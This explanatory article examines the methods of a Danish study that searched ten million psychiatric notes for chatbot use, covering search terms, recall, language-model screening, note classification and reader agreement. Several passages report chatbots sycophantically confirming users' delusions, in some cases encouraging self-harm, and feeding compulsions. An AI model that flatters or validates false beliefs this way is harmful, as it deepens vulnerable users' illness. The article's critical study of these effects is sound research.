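# How the Aarhus study searched ten million psychiatric notes for chatbot use

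## What the study set out to find, and where it looked

The Aarhus study searched psychiatric records for signs that artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots had made patients' illnesses worse. These chatbots are programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer typed messages in fluent prose by predicting one likely word after another. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, all of Aarhus University and its university hospital in Denmark, published the study in February 2026 in the journal *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. The three-page article is titled *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, and its subtitle includes the phrase "early data".

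By then journalists had reported on many people whose long conversations with chatbots ended in psychiatric crisis. The three researchers wanted to know whether the same thing was turning up in ordinary psychiatric care, as Petrova reported in *AI and mental health* (2026) for the news site PsyPost. They searched more than ten million notes that staff at one regional service had written about nearly 54,000 patients between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings returned 181 notes about 126 patients, fewer than one note in 55,000. The researchers read these notes and judged that 38 of the patients showed potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use, most often worsening delusions.

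The study uses "potentially harmful" for patients whose notes suggest that chatbot use contributed to their symptoms. In *New research*, Aarhus University's press statement on the study, the researchers stress that they have not documented a direct causal relationship. The word "potentially" expresses that reservation, but it is easily dropped. When Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field four months later in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, they described the 38 patients as having "documented harmful impacts".

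A patient's electronic health record is the digital file that holds their diagnoses, treatment and clinical notes, which are free-text entries written by health staff. Diagnoses are stored as standard codes that a computer can count, but no formal diagnostic system has an entry for illness connected with chatbots. The researchers searched the notes because any record of a patient's chatbot use was probably in a sentence that a nurse or doctor happened to type.

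A delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. A grandiose delusion concerns the person's own powers or mission. In a delusion of reference, ordinary events or words seem to carry a private message. Delusions are a main symptom of psychosis, the state in which someone loses contact with reality. The phrase "AI psychosis", now common in the press and in journals, refers to psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. Olisaeloka and colleagues call it a descriptive term and point out that it matches no existing diagnosis.

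The study is a case series, which describes patients who share a feature, without a comparison group. Here the shared feature is a note that mentions a chatbot. Because nobody compared these patients with similar ones who had never used a chatbot, the study can't show whether the users fared worse. Even "case series" may be generous. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026), a case report that Østergaard co-wrote, puts the term in quotation marks when it refers to the Aarhus study. The report doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that researchers who write a case series have usually examined or treated the patients, whereas the Aarhus researchers worked from notes written by other staff.

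### Where the question came from

Østergaard, a professor of psychiatry, had raised the possibility in an August 2023 editorial for *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. He had been trying out ChatGPT and had a "gut feeling" that it could be risky for people prone to delusions, he said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. According to Dolan's *ChatGPT psychosis?* (2025), the editorial argued that users know they are talking to a machine, yet the exchange feels like one with a living person. Østergaard suggested that this dissonance might set off psychosis in people already predisposed to it, especially when the chatbot goes along with far-fetched ideas.

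Østergaard had no verified cases, so he invented examples. One imagined patient believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. Another has stayed up all night working with the chatbot on a plan to save the planet by cutting carbon, and adds, "I have just emailed it to Al Gore." Two years later, Østergaard (2025) wrote in *Chatbots and delusions* that the concern had initially been based only on speculation.

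By 2025 Østergaard also had a more specific mechanism to propose. Developers tune chatbots on feedback from users, and users like agreement, so chatbots tend to confirm what users say and flatter them, which is usually called sycophancy. If a user prone to psychosis mentions a slightly improbable idea, and the chatbot supports it and each elaboration that follows, the idea may gradually develop into a delusion. In the same editorial Østergaard extended the worry to mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He thought the main trouble there would be replies that match and feed the user's elation, or conversations that keep the user up all night, more than the confirmation of false beliefs.

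Meanwhile, users, relatives and journalists had begun writing to Østergaard about episodes like the ones he had imagined. Dolan reports that monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. News coverage was growing at the time, and OpenAI had released an update to its GPT-4o model that critics found overly flattering. *The New York Times* described a Manhattan accountant who spent up to 16 hours a day with ChatGPT after asking it whether reality is a simulation. *The Wall Street Journal* described a 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness who came to believe that people around him were conspiring against him, and whose case ended in death.

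Stories like these establish little more than that something is worth looking into. Reporters hear from people who are willing to talk, have reason to choose the most striking cases, and cannot carry out psychiatric examinations. Clinicians had published almost nothing. The first case report by mental health professionals that Østergaard and his co-author could find dates from December 2025. It concerned a 26-year-old woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. She had been short of sleep and was taking medication for depression and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. The month the Aarhus article came out, Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, still described the evidence as media reports and personal accounts online, and knew of no epidemiological or population-level study.

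In a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), Østergaard had asked instead for case reports by clinicians who had examined the patient, interviews with people who had been through such episodes, and experiments with volunteers. The records search doesn't quite fit any of these. It is closest to the case reports, since professionals wrote the notes, but they wrote them in the course of treatment and mostly without this question in mind. However, a search can cover every patient of a service, including those whose stories no newspaper would print.

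The records end in June 2025, the month when readership of the old editorial surged, so staff wrote nearly all of the ten million notes before the subject became widely known. Press stories are therefore less likely to have shaped what they wrote, and few of them had any particular reason to ask a patient about chatbots.

The study had no external funding, but Østergaard had a stake in the result because he had proposed the hypothesis and also led the test of it. Before the study appeared, he said that he was personally "quite certain" of a causal relationship, but that his opinion was uninteresting until someone had tested it. Afterwards he said that the findings supported "our hypothesis". None of this is unusual in medicine, and he was open about it. But a note about a patient's chatbot use often leaves room for interpretation, so it matters how the researchers guarded against seeing what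 they expected. Petrova reports that Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen each read and judged the notes independently. This helps somewhat, though both belong to the same university and hospital as Østergaard.

### The psychiatric service of the Central Denmark Region

The Central Denmark Region is one of five regions that run Denmark's public hospitals. Its Psychiatric Services provide inpatient, outpatient and emergency care for about 1.4 million residents. *Do improved structural surroundings reduce restrictive practices in psychiatry?*, an earlier study of the same hospitals, describes one university hospital, which takes the most complicated and severely ill patients, and four regional hospitals, all under a single leadership. Most of the region's psychiatric professors work at the university hospital, so the researchers were searching their own organisation's records.

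The Central Denmark Region's psychiatric service saw 22,650 adults and 9,296 children and young people up to the age of 18 in 2024, about 32,000 people in all, according to *Nøgletal for psykiatrien* (2025), a statistical report from Danske Regioner, the regions' joint association. The study's total of nearly 54,000 patients over 34 months, about one for every 26 residents, is consistent with that, since many patients stay for more than a year while new ones keep arriving.

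Most of the region's psychiatric care is outpatient. In 2024 the region counted some 14,500 psychiatric admissions, about 215,000 outpatient visits and about 108,000 contacts by phone or video, so the ten million notes are not all from locked wards. They average more than 185 per patient, and many probably record routine appointments. Young people made up 29 per cent of the region's patients in 2024, which is relevant to a study of a new consumer technology. But neither the university's statement nor Petrova's account gives the ages of the patients in the search, or of the 38.

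Such a service has advantages for researchers. Hospital care is free to the patient, so the records do not favour people who can pay. Nearly all hospital care is also public, and *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, a study that used the same region's records to predict diabetes, notes that the vast majority of hospital contacts therefore appear in the data. *Are rates of pediatric bipolar disorder increasing?*, a Danish register study from 2014, reports that the country had no private psychiatric inpatient hospitals. A search of the region's records therefore covers close to all hospital psychiatry in a defined area. In a country where patients are spread among competing hospitals and insurers, one provider's files would cover an unknown share of the people in treatment. The group had also worked with this kind of material before, when it trained an algorithm on the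 records of 24,449 patients, including words from clinicians' notes, to predict who would develop schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

The service does not treat everyone with a mental illness, however. A Dane with a psychological problem normally goes first to a general practitioner. According to *Healthcare fragmentation, multimorbidity, potentially inappropriate medication, and mortality*, about 99 per cent of the population are on a practice's list, and hospital care requires a referral from the practice. Many patients never reach a hospital. *Socioeconomic position and mental health care use* explains that practitioners can refer patients with moderate depression to a psychologist, with a public subsidy, while guidelines direct severe cases to a psychiatrist. That psychiatrist may work in private practice, outside the regional hospitals.

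The search could not include notes made in these other places. Danish hospitals, general practices and municipalities each keep patient files in separate electronic systems, according to *I just felt that everything came tumbling down around me*, a study of cancer care for people with severe mental illness. Hospitals and practices usually exchange only letters or discharge summaries. So if someone told their family doctor that ChatGPT had revealed a conspiracy, and the doctor dealt with it alone, the remark stayed in the practice's file. The search would also have missed remarks made to a private psychologist or to a municipal worker who visits people with mental illness at home. It could not find people who told nobody in the health system.

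The records therefore over-represent serious illness. This makes them suitable for testing Østergaard's original hypothesis, which was about people prone to psychosis, because the service treats a great many of them. But they are a poor source for learning whether chatbots can make a healthy person ill, since people without a psychiatric history enter them only once something has gone badly wrong. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* itself interprets the Aarhus cases as a possible worsening of existing illness.

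That case report also shows that even when such a person does reach psychiatric care, little about the chatbot may be recorded. The patient, a Danish student in his twenties with no history of mental illness, came to a psychiatric emergency department convinced that politicians were calling on him through the media. He mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in correspondence with ChatGPT, but the staff did not pursue this. About six months after his discharge, he read a newspaper article on chatbots and delusions by a journalist who had looked for Danish cases and found none. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after he had contacted the journalist.

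## Choosing the records and the search words

The search covered every patient whom the region's psychiatric services treated between September 2022 and June 2025, whatever the diagnosis, and all the notes that staff wrote about them in that period. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the first three months fall before the public could use it. Neither Petrova nor Aarhus University explains the early start, but it is useful because any hits from those months would show how often the search words turn up for reasons unconnected with the new technology. The name "ChatGPT" should not occur in notes from that time, and a "chatbot" must be something older, such as the scripted assistant on a company's website.

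The researchers included patients without psychotic disorders in the search. Limiting it to psychotic disorders would have suited Østergaard's hypothesis about delusions, but it would have missed other kinds of harm, such as the suicidal thoughts and eating disorders that the study reported. Searching every type of note also helps find chatbot use, because a nurse may write down a remark about a chatbot after an evening conversation and no doctor may copy it into the discharge summary.

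The review *The mental health impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic* describes an earlier keyword search in the same region, which Jefsen and colleagues ran on the psychiatric notes of patients under 18. Between 1 February and 23 March 2020, they found 113 notes, on 94 children and adolescents, that described symptoms linked to the pandemic. The chatbot search covered 34 months and all age groups, and returned 181 notes. The pandemic disrupted far more lives, but staff also had it constantly in mind, and a keyword search can find only what they think is worth recording.

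The researchers searched for 22 terms: "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. A short list keeps the reading manageable. If a reader needs two minutes per note, the 181 matching notes take about six hours, so two people can each read them all in a day. A list that matched one note in a thousand would return 10,000 notes, and each reader would need more than 330 hours.

The search words include misspellings because a simple text search compares letters, so a search for "ChatGPT" would miss a note that contains only "ChatGBT". Petrova reports that the researchers got the list by asking ChatGPT how people most often mistype its name, and gives "chatboot", "ChatGBT" and "ChatJPT" as examples. The suggestions need not all be good, since a misspelling that nobody typed returns nothing. Language models are also fairly reliable at this kind of job. In *CUI-Curate*, a 2026 study of how to build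 lists of medical terms, lists made with GPT-5 had higher recall than lists made by hand for all five concepts tested. Many of the terms that the GPT-5 lists still missed never occurred in 10,000 sampled hospital notes, so a list can omit many terms and still miss few notes.

Still, the notes are a better source of misspellings than ChatGPT's answer, which is a guess about how people in general type. A program can list every distinct word in the records that differs from "ChatGPT" or "chatbot" by one or two letters, and a person can pick out the real errors in an afternoon. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (2026), a review of automated methods, describes a tool called NimbleMiner that compares the contexts in which words occur to find synonyms and abbreviations as well as misspellings.

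In Danish, the definite article is an ending, so "the chatbot" is "chatbotten". A search for the letters "chatbot" anywhere in the text finds that form, but a search for the whole word misses it. A search for "ChatGPT" can also miss "Chat GPT", written with a space. Neither Petrova nor the university explains how the search handled such forms, and anyone who repeats it should decide how to handle them before starting.

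### What the words miss and what they bring in

The main argument for building the list around ChatGPT is that it was the best-known chatbot from its release until the end of the period. Staff may also have used its name for any similar program. But it was never the only one. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) found ChatGPT documented as the product in 15 of 28 cases of AI psychosis at an American hospital. If a Danish nurse wrote that a patient talked to Gemini, Copilot or Snapchat's My AI, the search found the note only if "chatbot" or "ChatGPT" also appeared in it. The researchers acknowledge that their narrow list probably missed users of other products.

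Product names are easy to add, but a few need care because they have other meanings. "Claude" is also a man's name, and "replika", the name of a companion app, is the ordinary Danish word for a replica. General descriptions are harder to cover because staff can write "kunstig intelligens" (artificial intelligence), "sprogmodel" (language model) or that the patient talks to a robot on the internet. The search would miss a note saying that a patient "has been up all night with an AI that confirms she is chosen", which is what the study was looking for, because the note contains none of the search words.

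Adding "AI" to the search words would create problems because the term is so short. A search that ignores capitals and word boundaries would match every note containing the word "mail". Even as a whole word in capitals, AI can stand for aortic insufficiency, a leaking heart valve. *Development of a rule-based natural language processing algorithm to extract sleep information*, a 2026 study of children's medical notes, illustrates the problem with broad search words. "Sleep" appeared in 80.7 per cent of the notes that did mention a sleep matter, more than any other keyword, but also in 71.4 per cent of the notes that the search had picked out wrongly. Dropping such a word saves a lot of reading but loses relevant notes.

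The 22 terms can also bring in irrelevant notes. A note may mention a patient's school essay about ChatGPT, a complaint about an insurance company's chatbot, or chatbot use by the patient's brother. It may also record that the patient has *not* used a chatbot, or that a therapist suggested trying one. In *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026) used word rules to find information about housing, work and money in American hospital notes. Most of the false matches occurred because the rules missed a negation or treated a past, hypothetical or second-hand statement as a current fact about the patient. Irrelevant matches did little damage in the Aarhus study because two people read every note the search returned.

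### How much did the search find?

Recall and precision measure how well a search works. Recall is the share of all relevant notes that the search finds, and precision is the share of the notes found that are relevant. Saha and Edgcomb (2026) explain in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* that low recall means missed cases and low precision means frequent false alarms.

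Precision and recall both depend on what counts as relevant. If only patients with potentially harmful consequences from chatbot use count, the Aarhus search had a precision of 30 per cent (38 of 126 patients). If any chatbot use by the patient counts, its precision was higher. Readers can make up for low precision by discarding the false matches, but they can't make up for low recall because they never see the notes the search missed.

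Recall is also much harder to measure, because it requires the total number of relevant notes, including those the search missed, and nobody knows that total. Researchers can't use a figure from another study either, because recall varies widely between concepts. *Real‑World Clinical Characterization of Major Depressive Disorder and Treatment‑Resistant Depression* tested an off-the-shelf text-analysis program on many clinical concepts in records from two hospitals. The program's recall ranged from 10 to 100 per cent, and averaged 98.1 per cent only after the researchers added their own rules.

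The natural way to check for relevant notes that the search missed is to read a random sample of the unmatched notes and count the relevant ones. This works well for common subjects but fails for one as rare as chatbot use. The search returned 181 notes out of ten million, about 18 per million. Suppose the researchers had read 3,000 unmatched notes and found none relevant. If a share *p* of all unmatched notes is relevant, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is about 0.001, or 0.1 per cent (roughly three divided by the sample size). But 0.1 per cent of ten million is 10,000 notes, so the researchers still could not have ruled out that the search had caught 181 relevant notes and missed 10,000, a recall of less than 2 per cent.

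A recall that low is unlikely, but the sample would not show this. To show that the search had missed no more relevant notes than it found, the researchers would have had to read about 166,000 unmatched notes and find none that were relevant. At two minutes each, that would take more than 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work.

A more informative check is to add search words and count the new relevant notes they find. Suppose that 150 of the 181 notes concern a patient's own chatbot use, and that the researchers then search for "kunstig intelligens", "sprogmodel" and a dozen product names. If they find five more relevant notes, the original list caught 150 of the 155 known relevant notes, or 97 per cent. If they find 100 more, it caught 60 per cent. Both percentages are upper limits, since some relevant notes may contain none of the words on the longer list. When each further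 batch of words adds almost nothing, the researchers have some reason to think that few explicit mentions remain, though no word list can find chatbot use that staff never recorded.

Researchers can find the new words without guessing. Wang and colleagues began with terms from earlier studies and screening questionnaires, added synonyms from a medical dictionary, and then had a program search a large body of medical text for phrases of similar meaning. They filtered the result by hand. The Aarhus researchers had another good source in the notes of the 126 patients. Staff may write "ChatGPT" in one of a patient's notes and only "the AI" in another. At the study's average of about 185 notes per patient, these patients would have about 23,000 notes in total, few enough to check for other expressions that staff use. Publishing the number of hits for each search term would also let readers see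 whether the twenty misspellings contributed anything.

### Language models in place of word lists

A language model can sort notes by meaning, which avoids the problem of wording. The researcher has the model answer a question about each note, such as whether the patient uses an AI chatbot, and the yes-or-no answers replace the word match. Few psychiatric studies have used this method so far. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* covers 101 studies of English-language notes published from 2021 to 2025. Of these, 36 relied on rules such as word lists, 34 combined rules with machine learning, and only six used large language models. The Aarhus study's word search was therefore an ordinary type of method, though a very simple version of it.

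The nearest alternative in scale is an Oxford study, *Detection of Self-Harm in Electronic Mental Health Records* (Kormilitzin, Joyce and colleagues, 2026), which started from 5.2 million notes on 43,791 patients. The researchers rejected keyword search as biased towards cases that use the expected words, and had a small language model pick out notes that might describe self-harm. They applied it to only 1,000 randomly chosen patients, but it still flagged 11,655 notes, far more than their experts could read. Two experts labelled a random 1,352 of them, and a larger model reached 0.92 for both precision and recall on a held-out part of these. Those figures are good, but they cover only notes that the small model had already picked out. They don't measure how much self-harm it missed, so the Oxford method, like a keyword search, has a recall problem at the first step.

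Direct comparisons between words and models give mixed results. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the word rules had a precision of 0.96 but a recall of only 0.68. GPT-5, which the researchers had shown five worked examples, matched that precision and raised recall to 0.84. The rules could not tell, for instance, that a patient who "owns multiple homes" has secure housing. Their true recall was probably lower still, because the researchers had used the same rules to select the test passages. *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors* points the same way. On 85 notes from 22 patients, language models averaged an F1 score of 0.55, against 0.22 for plain word matching. (The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1.)

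Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in Colombia. In *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, they tested 11 openly available models on Spanish psychiatric notes. A set of fixed text patterns, built earlier from the same hospital's notes, had an average F1 score of 0.85. The best model scored 0.60 with instructions alone and 0.74 with a few examples. The best models reached a similar score to the patterns, 0.86, only after further training on 1,477 notes labelled by clinicians.

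Much of the disagreement probably comes from how carefully people built the word rules and how many ways there are to express what they were looking for. The Colombian patterns beat even the specially trained models at finding "cocaine", which two or three patterns cover. The models did better on matters such as changes in weight, which clinicians describe in many ways. Like cocaine, "ChatGPT" has one name and some misspellings, so a word search will find it about as well as any other method. A model is better suited to finding a note such as "The patient gets advice from a program on her phone", which describes chatbot use without naming it.

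The rarity of relevant notes is a more serious obstacle. If 300 of the ten million notes were relevant, a model that performed as well as the larger Oxford model did on self-harm would find 276 of them. But the Oxford model wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the notes without self-harm, and the same error rate across ten million notes would produce 300,000 false alarms, more than a thousand for each relevant note found. This estimate is too pessimistic, since the Oxford test notes were difficult ones and most psychiatric notes contain nothing resembling chatbot use. Yet even one error per thousand notes would produce 10,000 false alarms, whereas the Aarhus word search cannot have produced more than 181.

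Running a language model over all ten million notes would also take considerable time or money. In Frydman-Gani and colleagues' tests, one of the largest models took 81 seconds to check 100 notes for a single concept on a machine with four graphics processors. At that rate, ten million notes would take about 94 days. Wang and colleagues paid an estimated 0.8 US cents per passage of a few hundred characters with one of OpenAI's smaller models. At that price, ten million passages would cost $80,000, or half that with the discount for batch processing. Psychiatric notes are also among the most sensitive records a hospital holds, and Saha and Edgcomb advise running an open model on the institution's own computers so that no text leaves them.

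The language of the notes also matters. Frydman-Gani and colleagues attribute the models' weak initial results partly to how little Spanish was in their training data, and Danish has far fewer speakers than Spanish. Spiero, Rijk and colleagues (2026), who compared models on Dutch records in *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, note that little work exists on languages other than English. All the models in the English and Spanish comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better, but a team planning such a search would still have to test its model on Danish notes.

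Combining the two methods looks more promising than using either alone. Wang and colleagues accepted any finding that came from either the word rules or at least two of three model runs with different instructions. Recall rose to 0.90, and precision was still 0.93. A search for chatbot use could start with a broad word list, including "AI", "robot" and every known product name, to cut the ten million notes to some tens of thousands. A model could then sort those, and people could read what remained.

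A model could also make the random sample workable. At the speed Frydman-Gani and colleagues measured, the model could read the 166,000 unmatched notes in less than two days, while a person would need three years. If it raised one false alarm per thousand notes, the researchers would have only about 166 to read themselves. They would also need to know how many relevant notes the model misses. To test that, they could replace "ChatGPT" in the known cases with phrases like "an AI on her phone", mix those notes into the sample, and count how many the model finds.

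## Reading and sorting the 181 notes

A person has to interpret each mention of "ChatGPT" that a program finds in the notes. Olsen and Reinecke-Tellefsen independently read the 181 notes, looking for signs that chatbot use had contributed to a patient's symptoms. Petrova reports that when they disagreed about a note, they discussed it until they reached a consensus.

Reading the notes separately first helps reveal which ones are ambiguous, because a reader who already knows a colleague's verdict tends to go along with it. Suppose a nurse writes that a patient "has talked to ChatGPT about the surveillance and feels that it understands him". One reader could reasonably conclude that the chatbot confirmed a delusion, and the other that a frightened man found some comfort.

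Anyone repeating the study should write rules for such cases before starting to read. This can take a lot of work. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They drafted 53 labels for what a user or chatbot might do in a message, then cut the list to 28 over repeated trial runs. Each remaining label had examples of messages that did and did not fit. Neither Petrova nor Aarhus University describes written rules for the Danish notes.

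### From notes to patients

The search returned 181 notes from 126 patients, an average of 1.4 each. The result is a count of patients, so the readers sometimes had to combine several notes into one verdict. If one note records that a patient gets recipes from ChatGPT, and a later one that ChatGPT agrees she is being followed, the second is presumably enough to count her as potentially harmed. That is sensible, but it gives patients with many notes more chances to qualify. Aarhus University also reports a clear increase over time in record entries about potentially harmful chatbot use, and a single patient who brings up ChatGPT at every appointment can add several of these.

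Of the 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, eleven had worsened delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five had eating disorders. Petrova also mentions a few patients with worsened mania and others with obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and Dupré mentions depression in *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*. Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, to learn about their symptoms, try an informal kind of talk therapy or look for company when they were lonely. Twenty used them for practical tasks.

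Delusions are the largest category but account for only 29 per cent of the 38 patients. The three categories with exact numbers cover at most 22 patients, so at least 16 must have had some other problem. Neither Petrova nor the university breaks these down. The counts therefore don't support the claim in *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026) that chatbots reinforced delusions and mania in "a very high percentage" of cases.

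Gioino also writes that the researchers found benefits in "only 32" cases out of nearly 54,000 patient records, and Dupré makes the same comparison. But the researchers looked for benefits only in the notes of the 126 patients whose records mentioned a chatbot. Measured against all 54,000 patients, the harmful cases look just as negligible, at 0.07 per cent compared with 0.06 per cent for the constructive ones. The more informative comparison is between the 38 and the 32, which are close. (Even 38 out of 126 is not the rate of harm among chatbot users, since staff have little reason to write down uneventful use.)

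It is also unclear whether the groups overlap. If they are separate, the groups of 38, 32 and 20 total 90 patients, and 36 belong to no group. If they overlap, more than 36 patients belong to no group, and some of the "constructive" users are also among the harmed.

The three groups could easily overlap. The Danish student in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, moved on to advice about self-development, and developed severe mania with delusions over eight weeks. He would have fitted all three at different times.

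Using a chatbot for company does not rule out harm either. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group because they believed a chatbot had done damage. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, at 20 per cent. A note that a patient feels less lonely thanks to ChatGPT describes the patient only at the time of the appointment, so the label "constructive" is as provisional as "potentially harmful".

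### Different harms under one label

In the cases of delusion, the suspected harm comes from the chatbot's replies. The Danish student became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market. He believed his method would protect Europe from the tariffs the United States imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, according to the case report, whereas a friend would probably have objected.

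Tests suggest such replies were not unusual. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* describes an experiment in which researchers sent ChatGPT messages like those a psychotic person might write. Every version they tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies at a rate they considered unacceptable in medicine.

A note that mentions both a delusion and a chatbot does not show that the chatbot confirmed the delusion. Morrin and colleagues found delusions clearly present in 102 of their 185 accounts, but only 50 of those 102 clearly described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. In the other 52, the chatbot may have validated the beliefs without anyone mentioning it, or it may have played a different part. A patient can also have a delusion about a chatbot, such as that it is spying on him, without any encouragement from it.

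By Petrova's description, the six patients with suicidal thoughts or self-harm include both patients whose suicidal thoughts the chatbot appeared to worsen and patients who asked it about methods of self-harm. A person who asks about methods is already in danger, and whether the chatbot adds to the danger depends on its answer. It may refuse and suggest a crisis line, or it may give the information. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots often acknowledged the feelings of users who disclosed suicidal thoughts, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. If a note records only the patient's question, its reader can't tell how the chatbot answered.

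The five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on counting calories. Even a correct calorie count for a slice of bread can worsen the disorder, without any flattery from the chatbot. The patient could also get that number from a food label or a diet app, but a chatbot may be more convenient because it will estimate the calories in a whole meal from a description and keep answering for as long as the patient asks.

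People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have recurring unwanted thoughts and repeat certain acts to relieve the distress. Some of the patients used chatbots in this way. Someone afraid of having left the stove on might ask a chatbot whether the house could burn down, feel better for a few minutes, and ask again. A human companion would eventually notice the pattern or lose patience. Even if the chatbot's replies are all accurate and kind, the relief they bring strengthens the urge to ask.

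So the figure of 38 combines different possible effects of chatbots. Making chatbots agree with users less often might help people with delusions, but it would do little about calorie counting. Researchers who repeat the search would learn more if they recorded what the chatbot reportedly did as well as which symptom got worse. They could use headings such as "confirmed a belief", "gave dangerous information" and "served a compulsion", with another for notes that lack this detail.

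### What "potentially" allows

The readers were looking for indications that chatbot use had contributed to symptoms, which is a low standard. A note could meet it without evidence that the symptoms got worse after the patient began using the chatbot, and the contribution could be small. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, describes a patient whose clinicians saw the chatbot as one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, treatment and mental state, but not as the primary cause of the psychosis. Such a patient would presumably count as potentially harmed, as would any for whom the chatbot was the main influence.

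A low bar is reasonable in an early search for a new kind of harm, because a strict standard would hide a real problem for longer. Drug regulators similarly ask doctors to report suspected side effects without waiting for proof. Such a search produces a list of cases worth investigating, but later descriptions often present it as more than that.

The university's statement is firmer than the label. It says that chatbot use "seemed to have had negative consequences" for the 38 patients and "likely" worsened some delusions. Dupré's headline says that chatbot use "can cause" mental illness to get worse. The strongest wording is in *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. It says that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening conditions and suicides. Neither Petrova nor the university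 mentions any suicide among the 38 patients.

A scale with several grades would have conveyed the uncertainty better than a single label. The clinicians who worked with Morrin rated each feature of an account as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent, and the published totals include only the features rated as present. With a similar scale, readers of the Aarhus study could see how many of the 38 cases were clear and how many were only suggested by the notes.

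No scale can make up for what the notes leave out, however. The readers did not see the conversations, only what staff had chosen to record of what patients had chosen to tell them. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, points out that some patients disclose that they use a chatbot but not what they have shared with it. A note that a patient "uses ChatGPT a lot" can therefore be accurate but omit the exchange that mattered. Staff may also make what they hear sound milder or more serious. "ChatGPT agrees with him" could describe one polite sentence from the chatbot or weeks of elaborate encouragement.

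### How closely did the readers agree?

Neither Petrova nor the university reports how often the two readers disagreed before their discussions. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the notes were too vague to support a firm count. The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of patients on whom both readers gave the same verdict, though two people who guess will also agree some of the time.

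Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the largest agreement beyond chance that is possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than guessing would produce. The following numbers are invented, but they have the size of the Aarhus study. Suppose the two readers gave these verdicts on the 126 patients before any discussion:

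| | Second reader: harmful | Second reader: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: harmful | 32 | 7 | 39 |
| First reader: not harmful | 7 | 80 | 87 |
| Total | 39 | 87 | 126 |

The two readers agree on 32 + 80 = 112 patients, or 89 per cent. If each reader gave 39 "harmful" verdicts at random, both would say "harmful" for about 12 patients (39 × 39 / 126) and "not harmful" for about 60 (87 × 87 / 126). They would therefore agree by chance on about 72 patients, or 57 per cent. Kappa is (0.889 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573), or about 0.74.

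Researchers differ on how much agreement is enough. *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study*, which tested how consistently two people extracted information from childhood cancer patients' files, uses a common scale on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. McHugh, in a 2012 guide to the method, calls anything below 0.60 inadequate. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 126 patients. For the invented example, McHugh's formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from barely adequate to excellent.

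The table is more informative than the kappa alone. In the example, the readers agree that 32 patients were potentially harmed and disagree about 14, so the final count after discussion could be anything from 32 to 46. If it were 38, anyone who saw the table could tell that the count included six patients the two readers had at first disagreed about.

A kappa of 0.74 may be too optimistic for this kind of judgement. Morrin and colleagues compared their clinicians' ratings before a third rater settled the differences. The clinicians agreed perfectly on deaths by suicide and had a kappa of 0.74 for hospital admission, both fairly concrete events. Kappa was 0.52 for whether the person had delusions and 0.53 for whether an existing illness had got worse, which is closest to what the Aarhus readers had to judge. The Aarhus readers may have agreed more often, because notes by trained staff probably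 describe symptoms more clearly than accounts from the public do. But people disagree even when they can read the full conversations. Moore and colleagues labelled individual chat messages and had a kappa of 0.61, using a version of the measure for three or more readers.

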